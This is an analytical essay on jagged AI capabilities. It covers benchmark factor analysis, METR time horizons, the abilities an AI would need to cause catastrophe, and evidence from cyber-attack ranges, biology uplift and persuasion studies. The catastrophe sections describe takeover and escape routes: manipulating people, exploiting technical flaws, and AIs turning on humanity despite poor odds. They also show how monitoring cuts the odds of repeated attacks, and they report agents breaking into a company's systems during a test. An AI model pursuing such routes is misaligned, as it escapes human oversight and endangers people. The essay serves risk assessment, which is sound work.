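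The usual way to summarise this pattern is *principal component analysis*. It takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, with the squared weights adding up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

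If $\lambda_1$ is the variance of the first component and there are $n$ benchmarks, the first component explains a share $\lambda_1/n$ of the total variance. When every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation $r$,

$$\frac{\lambda_1}{n}=\frac{1+(n-1)r}{n}$$

Unrelated benchmarks would give a share of only $1/n$, and perfectly correlated ones would give 100%.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that, for recent leading models, the largest component has an eigenvalue ($\lambda_1$) of 9.53 and accounts for 79.4% of the variance in scores. These figures imply 12 benchmarks with a typical correlation of about 0.78. In random tables of the same size, $\lambda_1$ exceeds 1.79 only 5% of the time, so chance can't explain the result.

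Estimates of the share range from about half to 90%, depending largely on which models and benchmarks are in the table. The 90% estimate comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used only 19 models and five fairly old benchmarks. (For human intelligence tests, the paper gives a typical share of 40% to 60%.) The estimate of about half comes from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers a wider range of tasks, including video and computer use. Epoch AI filled gaps in its table with estimates based on similar models.

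*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It treats this partly as a defect of the benchmarks, many of which measure much the same thing. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) finds that one factor explains almost 70% of the variance, but that up to three components are larger than chance would produce.

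Two earlier studies disagreed even about the number of factors. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Burnell and others found separate factors for language modelling, comprehension and reasoning in 2023, while Ilić and Gignac found only one factor in 2024. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, because a set of tests can reveal the structure of ability only if it covers most of the relevant abilities.

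### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which the earlier comparison of Fable and Astra used, goes a step further and gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Overview* says that it combines 41 benchmarks. The formula is in Epoch AI's *Methodology*:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply that benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

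For example, ARC-AGI and a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Because the benchmarks cover overlapping sets of models, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

The formula has only one $C_m$ for each model, so it can't represent a model that is excellent at code and poor at vision, and it treats the difference as error. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number can't really capture a model's abilities and says it uses one for simplicity.

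It still works surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. It also explained 85% of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), while individual benchmarks with enough data explained a median of 62%.

The units are harder to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ points, whose spacing also depends on the modeller's assumptions. Epoch AI reports that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024. This is a useful measure of pace, but it doesn't show whether a ten-point gain at the top of the scale is as large an improvement as one lower down.

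### What the single factor leaves out

The largest pattern left over in Epoch AI's analysis is skill at computer-based tasks combined with weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised this as a description of Claude. The five models with the most "Claudiness" were all Anthropic's, and the five with the least were all OpenAI's. The pattern is only borderline significant, but Ho and colleagues found something similar in the errors of their formula. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that used images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

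The pattern seems to reflect what companies choose to work on. Epoch AI uses it to distinguish two explanations of the common factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the others, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but Claudiness is modest evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's heavy investment in coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

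Age also inflates the correlations. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Similarly, a 2025 model beats a 2019 model at almost everything, even if the abilities being tested have little to do with each other. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. *BenchScope* (2026), which covers more than 8,400 models, found that some pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively when it compares models only within a group.

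A strong common factor limits how far one ability can get ahead of the others. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI is 0.90. If we treat this as an ordinary correlation, the part of a score that the ECI can't predict has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-0.90^2}\approx0.44$ times the standard deviation of scores across models. If the models represent three years of steady progress, that is about four and a half months of progress, and a model two standard deviations above its predicted score would be nine months ahead on that ability. For the benchmark with the weakest correlation, 0.46, those figures roughly double. These estimates are rough because some of the error is noise and the ECI includes the benchmarks it is predicting.

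The limit applies to comparisons between models, not comparisons with people. In the earlier invented example, five abilities rise at the same pace, so every pair would have a correlation of exactly 1 across successive versions of the system, and the first component would explain all the variance. The strongest ability would still pass the human average four years before the weakest. Principal component analysis can't detect that gap because it first subtracts each benchmark's average.

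Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity can't show whether AI as a whole is improving faster in one domain than in others, because the method scales every domain to rise at the general pace. They can show that a particular model is unusually good in one domain for its general level. In *Domain-specific ECI*, a mathematics score of 160 beside a general score of 155 means that the model does as well at mathematics as one would expect from a general score of 160.

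### Time horizons in different fields

METR's time horizons do use a human yardstick, and its 2025 comparison across fields estimated 50% horizons from scores on nine existing benchmarks.

| Field | Horizon in early 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
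| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | Doubling about every 20 months |

Time horizons grew at least exponentially in every field where METR could measure their growth, so the general rise is real. But fields that grow at the same rate don't converge. If one horizon is 50 times shorter than another and both double every four months, the shorter one stays $\log_2 50\approx5.6$ doublings behind, or nearly two years. Self-driving is falling further behind because its horizon takes 20 months to double, and in that time a horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold.

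These estimates are noisy. METR often had only an overall score for a benchmark and had to assume how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. Many of the human completion times are also estimates. The method failed for video because longer videos were not much harder for the models. Researchers may also choose to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would leave out the fields where progress is slowest.

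METR still cited this comparison on its main page on time horizons in 2026, but computer use may have been catching up. A two-minute horizon in March 2025 that doubled every four months would have reached about 45 minutes by September 2026. That month, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. If the score counts only fully completed tasks, computer use appears to have advanced faster than METR's trend implied, but this is weak evidence because the two benchmarks are different.

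### Will the gaps close?

Toner expects AI to keep getting better and to keep failing in important ways. She doesn't claim that any of her examples will stay out of reach. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things and may be very disruptive before then. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, will shape what happens along the way.

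Her case is strong because no single fix addresses all the causes of unevenness. With more computing power, developers would still have to wait to learn whether a business strategy worked, and the rules of a university's finance office would still be unwritten. Meanwhile, developers can keep improving the abilities that a computer can check. METR's figures show how AI can improve in every area while the gaps remain, and Mollick adds that every sudden advance so far has left new areas where AI still needs a person.

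One reply is that the gaps will stop mattering. According to Mollick, the writer Tomas Pueyo argues that AI's abilities are growing quickly while human ability stays nearly fixed, so AI will eventually exceed people even where it is comparatively weak. This is compatible with Toner's view, since AI's abilities can all rise above the human level and remain as uneven as ever. Pueyo and Toner differ mainly on how much the years before that point matter, and they matter a great deal if one of the early abilities is dangerous.

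Others expect the gaps themselves to close. General methods have closed gaps before. Epoch AI notes that language models trained simply to predict text overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games suggests that models are also getting better at learning tasks they were not trained on. If that continues, developers won't have to find and fill every gap separately.

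AI that automates AI research could even out abilities further. Poor memory, clumsy computer use and the lack of a good reward for planning are all research problems, and very many automated researchers could work on them at once. Toner mentions this view and says its supporters may be right. It has become more plausible since she spoke, because OpenAI reported that its agents' success on research tasks rose during 2026.

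Research depends on some of the abilities that are hardest to train. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could run experiments but were poor at judging which ones were worth pursuing. Automated research may therefore begin in earnest only after some of the worst gaps have closed, and even then it would have to wait for evidence from the physical world, which is slow to gather. In at least some fields, gaps seem more likely to last for years than to close quickly, although automated research could prove that forecast wrong faster than anything else.

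Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an unusual task that no developer has trained for rise with the common factor. If they do, general progress is improving abilities that developers haven't targeted. If they don't, each ability probably needs its own investment, which would fit Toner's view. The test is hard to run because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

Other evidence would be easier to recognise. Toner's forecast would look more likely if heavy spending on one field kept producing gains only in that field, or if computer use and physical work stayed as far behind software as they are now. It would look less likely if a model learned a job over several weeks as well as a new employee does, because that would weaken two of the causes of unevenness. It would also look less likely if an automated researcher found and fixed a weakness without people first building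 the training tasks. The fall in the jaggedness index between two Gemini models is much weaker evidence, since it rests on two tests.

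## Which abilities would an AI need to cause a catastrophe?

If the gaps in AI's abilities last for years, the first AI that could cause a catastrophe may still be worse than most people at many things. How much worse depends on who does the harm. In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm, so the AI has to supply only what that person lacks. In *autonomous action*, the AI carries out a harmful plan by itself, so a single step it can't do may stop it.

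### Bostrom's superpowers

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if we learned an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would still know almost nothing about what it could do, since it might be good at IQ tests and little else. He lists six skills, which he calls *superpowers*, that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises them.

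| Superpower | What an AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategising | Reaching distant goals despite opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining human support and escaping control |
| Hacking | Stealing money and computing power, and escaping control |
| Technology research | Creating military or surveillance technology |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on influence |

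An AI's skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined skill of the rest of the world in that area. An AI that could outdo any single hacker wouldn't qualify if the world's security experts could keep it out by working together.

An AI would not need all six abilities at the start. If it were good enough at intelligence amplification, it could improve itself until it had the other five. If it were brilliant only at strategy, it might get human researchers to improve it instead. Bostrom thinks an early self-improving AI could well be lopsided, very good at programming but with little understanding of people.

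A lopsided AI could begin the process that leads to catastrophe, but in Bostrom's main scenario it is no longer lopsided when it does the harm. The argument assumes that a lopsided AI can do AI research well enough to remove its own weaknesses. That is far from certain, given the poor judgement of the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

Bostrom is unsure whether an AI could have one superpower for long without the others. Creating even one of them may be as hard as creating general human intelligence. He imagines an AI that is superhuman only at designing new technology, but says that to design things that work, it might also need to interpret vague requests, predict how a design will behave in practice, cope with unexpected faults and obtain materials.

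Bostrom also retells a takeover scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the AI uses only one superpower, technology research. Bostrom says the other steps, which include finding a person willing to help, need no more than human intelligence. But human-level intelligence was well beyond any AI in 2014. The scenario therefore requires an AI that is far above human level in one ability and at least near human level in several others.

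The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether more intelligence brings more power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a fairly small advance in mental ability over other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase in brain size came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. This is a good objection to inferring danger from general intelligence alone. It is weaker against the list of superpowers, which describes what an AI could accomplish.

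### Sotala's separate routes

Kaj Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) drops the assumption that a dangerous AI has to be superintelligent. It discusses *crucial capabilities*, abilities that could lead to catastrophe and could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Sotala's summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. An AI with the abilities needed to take over the world could do so even if it were "dumb" in every other respect. Sotala therefore rejects the common argument that superintelligence isn't worth worrying about because intelligence has many dimensions.

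Sotala also sets a lower threshold for catastrophe. Bostrom's term *decisive strategic advantage* means a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. To this he adds *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a risk of serious global damage and at least ten million deaths. An AI that destroyed itself along with most of civilisation would cause a catastrophe without ever dominating the world.

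How much ability an AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on the world's defences. A level of skill in biological warfare that would be very dangerous to a poorly defended world might be less so to a better prepared one. Sometimes access makes exceptional ability unnecessary. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they were authorised to use a nuclear power's arsenal.

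An AI could also gain its freedom in several ways that require different abilities. To escape, it would have to exploit a technical weakness or manipulate someone. But its developers might release it voluntarily because they want profit, fear competitors, wrongly believe it is safe or think it deserves to be free. A criminal or terrorist might also release it on purpose. Or it could stay formally confined while a company follows all its advice, because the advice has always been right and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. These routes can combine. Sotala's *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016) notes that an AI that had gained power gradually could later find a way to gain much more.

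Sotala calls these risks *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, a disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as the most likely of its causes, while a *conjunctive* disaster, which needs several conditions at once, is at most as likely as the least likely of them.

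Most of Sotala's routes, however, require an AI to succeed at several steps, such as escaping and then attacking. The routes may also share a requirement. If they all need long-term planning, an AI that can't do it will fail at all of them, so having more routes adds very little danger.

Sotala suggests that a low chance of success may not deter weak AIs from acting. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, many developers build AIs that are not yet very capable, and each AI reasons that a stronger rival may soon act first. The AIs turn on humanity despite the poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. The scenario still requires AIs that are good enough at strategy to reason about their rivals.

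### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Chess suggests that an AI may not need every skill that people use for a task. When computers first beat the world's best players, those players probably still had better intuition about a position. The computers won because they could search through far more possible moves.

Go is an even clearer case. Programs that could beat the best human players had a blind spot that intermediate players could exploit once they knew about it. Before anyone found it, most people would probably have said a program needed the missing skill to play so well.

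An AI's lack of a skill that a human attacker would need is reassuring only if the AI has no way around it. For example, an AI with poor scientific taste might compensate by trying every promising idea at once, if trials were cheap. The agents in the Kirgis study had the budget to do something like this but didn't.

Games are also an easy setting for such substitutions, because the rules and the goal never change. Outside games, opponents can respond to a narrow strength by changing the rules. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worries about an AI that can only trade shares but does it so well that it acquires much of the world's wealth. Another replies that governments would close the electronic markets long before that. These are only forum comments, but the reply seems right to me about where specialists are vulnerable. Unlike a more general AI, one that can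 only trade couldn't look for another source of power once the markets closed.

The Go programs were vulnerable in the same way, since people beat them after finding the flaw. Defenders against a dangerous AI might find its blind spot too, but they may not get another chance if they fail the first time.

### Does unevenness make AI safer?

Morris and colleagues give the main argument that jaggedness reduces risk. They say that complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on a single skill, because they require a combination of reasoning, coding and knowledge of the field. A very jagged AI may be unable to carry out a plan that spans several fields, so it would depend on people to fill the gaps, and those people would probably also oversee it more closely. They conclude that such a system arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than one with more even abilities.

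They offer this as a hypothesis and call for research to test it. The hypothesis is plausible when an AI acts autonomously, because the people who fill the gaps in its abilities would usually object to a harmful plan. Even then, a helper who sees only one harmless-looking part of the plan may have no reason to object. The hypothesis fails for misuse, because the person who fills the gaps wants the plan to succeed.

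An AI that lacks a skill could also get help from another AI instead of a person. Models from different companies have different weaknesses, so a group of AIs that could pass work to one another could be better at its weakest skill than any member is at its own. An AI's dependence on people would then protect us only as long as no other AI could do the step it is weak at.

Morris and colleagues also describe the opposite danger, the "Golem Problem", named after the powerful clay servant of Jewish legend. An AI with superhuman ability in a narrow field but no common sense might pursue the goal it was given without anticipating the consequences. It could cause an accident, and it might also be easier to misuse. They give the example of a model that is very good at cyber-attack but bad at resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around its training to refuse harmful requests.

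Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, makes a similar point about an AI that can explain biological weapons well but can't judge the intentions of the person asking. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that a single AI could cause a catastrophe without intending to, as long as it was competent enough to make and carry out the plans that led to it.

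These arguments are compatible because they concern different weaknesses. An AI that can't plan is less able to cause harm, while one that can't foresee side effects or recognise a malicious request is less able to avoid it. We therefore can't tell from a high jaggedness index whether a system is safer or more dangerous.

The floor still matters a great deal. Morris and colleagues expect dangerous spikes to become more likely as the floor rises, because specialised abilities can draw on general ones. They also think an AI with very poor memory or planning is unlikely to have much effect on society, however good it is at mathematics. But they don't recommend watching only the floor, since an unexpected spike in the ability to find software flaws could endanger power grids or banks before defences catch up.

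### A plan with one weak step

A simple invented example shows how much difference one weakness can make. Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must succeed, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. An AI succeeds 95% of the time at four of the steps but only 5% of the time at the fifth. The chance that the whole plan works is

$$0.95^4\times0.05\approx0.04$$

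or about 4%. If the AI became perfect at its four strong steps, this would rise only to 5%. If it improved from 5% to 50% at the weak step, the chance would rise to about 41%. For an AI acting alone, the floor across the steps matters far more than the height of its spikes.

Now suppose a person does the weak step and succeeds 90% of the time. The chance that the plan works becomes

$$0.95^4\times0.90\approx0.73$$

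Coey has a general formula for this kind of cooperation. If $q_i^{H}$ is the human's skill at task $i$ and $q_i^{AI}$ is the AI's, the best they can achieve together is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\max\{q_i^{H},q_i^{AI}\}$$

where whoever is better does each task. Coey uses it to explain how companies can profit from AI before its worst abilities reach human level, but it applies equally well to people with harmful aims. Suppose the person who is 90% reliable at the fifth step has only a 20% chance at each of the others. Alone, that person would succeed about once in 700 attempts. The AI alone would succeed about once in 25. Together they would usually succeed.

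In practice, 73% may be too high. The person has to know which step to take over, and many of the consultants in the study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues failed to notice when GPT-4's answers were wrong. Coey points out that some messy jobs are also hard to divide, so people may have to give the AI a bundle of tasks that includes some it does badly. If the step the AI does badly takes years of practice to learn, very few people who want to cause a catastrophe will be able to do it.

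The AI might also succeed by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 4% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of fifty succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.04)^{50}\approx0.87$$

The most important assumption here is that failures go unnoticed and have no consequences. If someone notices one failure in ten, and stops all further attempts after the first one noticed, the chance of success within fifty attempts falls from 87% to about 30%. It falls to about 8% if they notice half of the failures. Monitoring that misses most failures can therefore prevent most catastrophes of this kind.

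Whether attempts are independent matters just as much, and METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that repeated attempts at the same task often are not. Suppose the 5% in the example is the chance that the AI has the missing skill at all, and that an AI with the skill always succeeds at that step. The first attempt still has a 4% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of fifty attempts succeeds is only 5%, because an AI without the skill fails every time. A safety test that runs the plan once can't distinguish this case from one with independent attempts, where the risk over fifty attempts is 87%.

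Trying different plans would help the AI more than repeating the same one, as long as some of them avoid the weak step. If the AI found a plan without that step, the remaining four steps would all succeed about 81% of the time. This calculation illustrates the chess argument. It also shows why Sotala's list of routes matters, since a weakness that protects people on one route may be irrelevant on another.

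### Best case or worst case?

Coey observes that people who judge AI by its best performance tend to think it is advancing quickly, while those who judge it by its worst think it is advancing slowly. Best-case performance matters more when one success is enough and failures do little harm. Coey's example is mathematics, where one correct proof settles a question no matter how many earlier attempts failed. Worst-case performance matters more when one failure could do irreversible damage, as when a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a vulnerable person.

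Like the mathematician, an attacker who can keep trying in secret needs only one success, so a model that usually fails may still be useful. For the people running an AI in a power station, however, one terrible decision may outweigh a long record of good ones. Anyone assessing the risk from a single model may therefore need to know about both its most successful attacks and its worst decisions.

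Coey argues that waiting for a very jagged AI's weakest abilities to reach human level before treating it as dangerous is closer to reckless than cautious, because its best abilities will be far beyond people's by then, as in the earlier invented case.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that specialised abilities, wide deployment and influence over important decisions can create serious risks even if an AI isn't broadly superior to humans. It also argues that a high score, even a superhuman one, doesn't establish that an AI could cause a catastrophe. An assessment has to connect the ability to a particular use, identify how things could go wrong, and work out the consequences. Greater ability doesn't always increase the risk, because it may also help defenders.

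### Which dangers need a high floor?

How capable an AI must be to cause a catastrophe depends partly on how much of the means of destruction already exists. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) sets out a chain of conditions that would together be enough for a fast catastrophe through misuse. The necessary knowledge must be available or quick to obtain, and the system must rapidly turn it into control over something that can do the damage. The paper says these conditions aren't necessary, since a catastrophe could also happen slowly or by accident.

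The paper describes three routes to catastrophe. In the first, something capable of causing one already exists, guarded only by a narrow barrier of authorisation. In the second, the attack is entirely digital, so the AI can quickly find or generate any missing information. In the third, someone has to engineer the means of destruction in the physical world.

A spike in one ability could be enough to get past a single barrier if people supply the rest of the plan. An AI carrying out a digital attack on its own would need several technical skills and enough planning ability to recover from mistakes, but no physical skill. Physical engineering is probably the most demanding, because it involves materials, equipment and experiments that take time and may attract attention. People misusing an AI could do much of that work themselves, but an autonomous AI would have to use robots or get people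 to help.

| Danger | What the AI has to supply | Floor it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A capable person misuses AI | The ability that the person lacks | Low |
| People put an AI in charge of something dangerous and it makes a terrible mistake | Enough good results for people to trust it | Low, and poor judgement increases the risk |
| An AI carries out a digital attack alone | Technical skill, planning and recovery from errors | High in those abilities, but possibly low elsewhere |
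| An AI takes control of the world and keeps it | Strategy, influence, resources and control of physical equipment | High in most abilities, or enough skill at AI research to acquire them |

These judgements are about what each danger requires, not how likely it is or whether any current system has the abilities. The judgement about digital attacks is the least certain, because it depends on how far great technical skill can make up for weak planning. An AI that can make many attempts with little effort and without anyone noticing may need much less planning than a human attacker would. But if defenders notice early failures and respond, the AI will have to adapt to an intelligent opponent, which requires many of the abilities in which AI has been weakest.

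## Has a dangerous ability matured before general competence?

OpenAI and Anthropic tighten their precautions without waiting for AGI. Each company lists several dangerous domains, sets capability thresholds for them, and tests new models against each threshold separately.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High in any domain until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research. Anthropic has thresholds for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons. Its lower weapons threshold, CB-1, concerns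 existing weapons, and its higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons.

Stronger safeguards apply as soon as a model's ability in any one domain reaches the threshold for that domain. Its average and weakest abilities make no difference, so a model could require these safeguards even if it can't plan a child's summer.

A dangerous ability could also count as mature when AI matches human experts at it, which might happen long before it reaches a threshold, or when AI can cause a catastrophe with it, which might not happen until long after.

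### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The best evidence concerns cyber-attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an AI agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). The agent has to scout the network, steal login details, move from one machine to another and figure out how unfamiliar software works. It has the usual tools of a professional security tester and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

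AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish AISI's multi-step cyberattack test, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

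In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed one simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, the difference could be due to luck. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed that one before. Cooling Tower includes operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes in places such as factories and power stations.

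Small gains in reliability at each step make a large difference to a 32-step attack. If all the steps were equally hard and the agent had one chance at each, it would need to succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time ($0.3^{1/32}$) to have a 30% chance of finishing, and about 98.4% of the time to have a 60% chance. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can retry many of them, but a model that improves only slightly at each step could still go from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

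Both simulations were much easier than attacking a well-defended company. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The lack of defenders is a serious limitation because defenders who notice even some failed attempts can make repeated attacks much less likely to succeed. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

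AISI then spent five months building a harder test, Zero Energy. It simulates a company that does confidential research, with a single login system, a separate workstation for the administrator and encrypted internal traffic. The agent must obtain an encrypted version of the administrator's password. In December 2026, UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, citing The Guardian, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. It took 15 hours and cost about $168 on average. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but was much slower, and earlier OpenAI models never succeeded.

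Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but even that would be high enough for almost any attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones. However, it was also smaller and simpler, with no cloud services, real users or security team. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against use in cyber-attacks, so the result measures the model's ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do.

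### From High to Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. In August the company said it could not rule out a Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had met the Critical threshold.

A model meets the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits of every severity, without human help. Or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

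Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it assembled a test from 20 newer, serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

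These are serious results, although OpenAI's announcement gives details of only a few systems and the threshold requires "many". Experts led some of the tests, so it is hard to tell how much the model did alone. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it published, or it may have preferred the higher rating when in doubt. By then there was also evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that summer.

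In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work, to a small group of approved customers and rated it Critical too. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux operating system, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same setup. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, 588 of the 948 flaws were previously unknown. Researchers also used the model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, classified as high severity.

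Mozilla's classification is a useful outside check because nearly all the other figures come from OpenAI. The model still scored only 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether it can exploit a particular flaw it is given. Those failures may not matter to an attacker who can choose among many flaws.

### Help with biology

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner, because a written test can't show whether someone could do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned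 half of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other half to use only the internet.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that AI helped or hindered them.

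The experiment does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the experiment had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis of all five tasks together, which the researchers added afterwards, estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, from a slight harm to a large benefit.

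The details fit the pattern of jagged abilities. Leading models already outperformed experts on written tests about laboratory problems, but both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not have known enough to spot such errors or ask good follow-up questions. A trained biologist might have got far more from the same models.

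The experiment also used models that are now old. When it began in June 2025, participants used systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them only partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as an estimate of the worst that leading AI could do. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and the necessary materials, which a person with harmful aims would first have to obtain.

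In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached CB-1, its threshold for existing weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and the smaller Sol, High for biological and chemical weapons, which is below Critical. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that either model deserves a Critical rating in biology, but he isn't sure. He notes that their scores on the tests for High had fallen slightly.

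AI's ability in biology therefore seems to have reached a level that worries the companies, but no public experiment shows how much the models of late 2026 would help someone make a weapon. A null result from mid-2025 can't settle that, because it came from tests of earlier models.

### Persuasion

AI's advantage over human experts is easier to measure in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a non-political topic.

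The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
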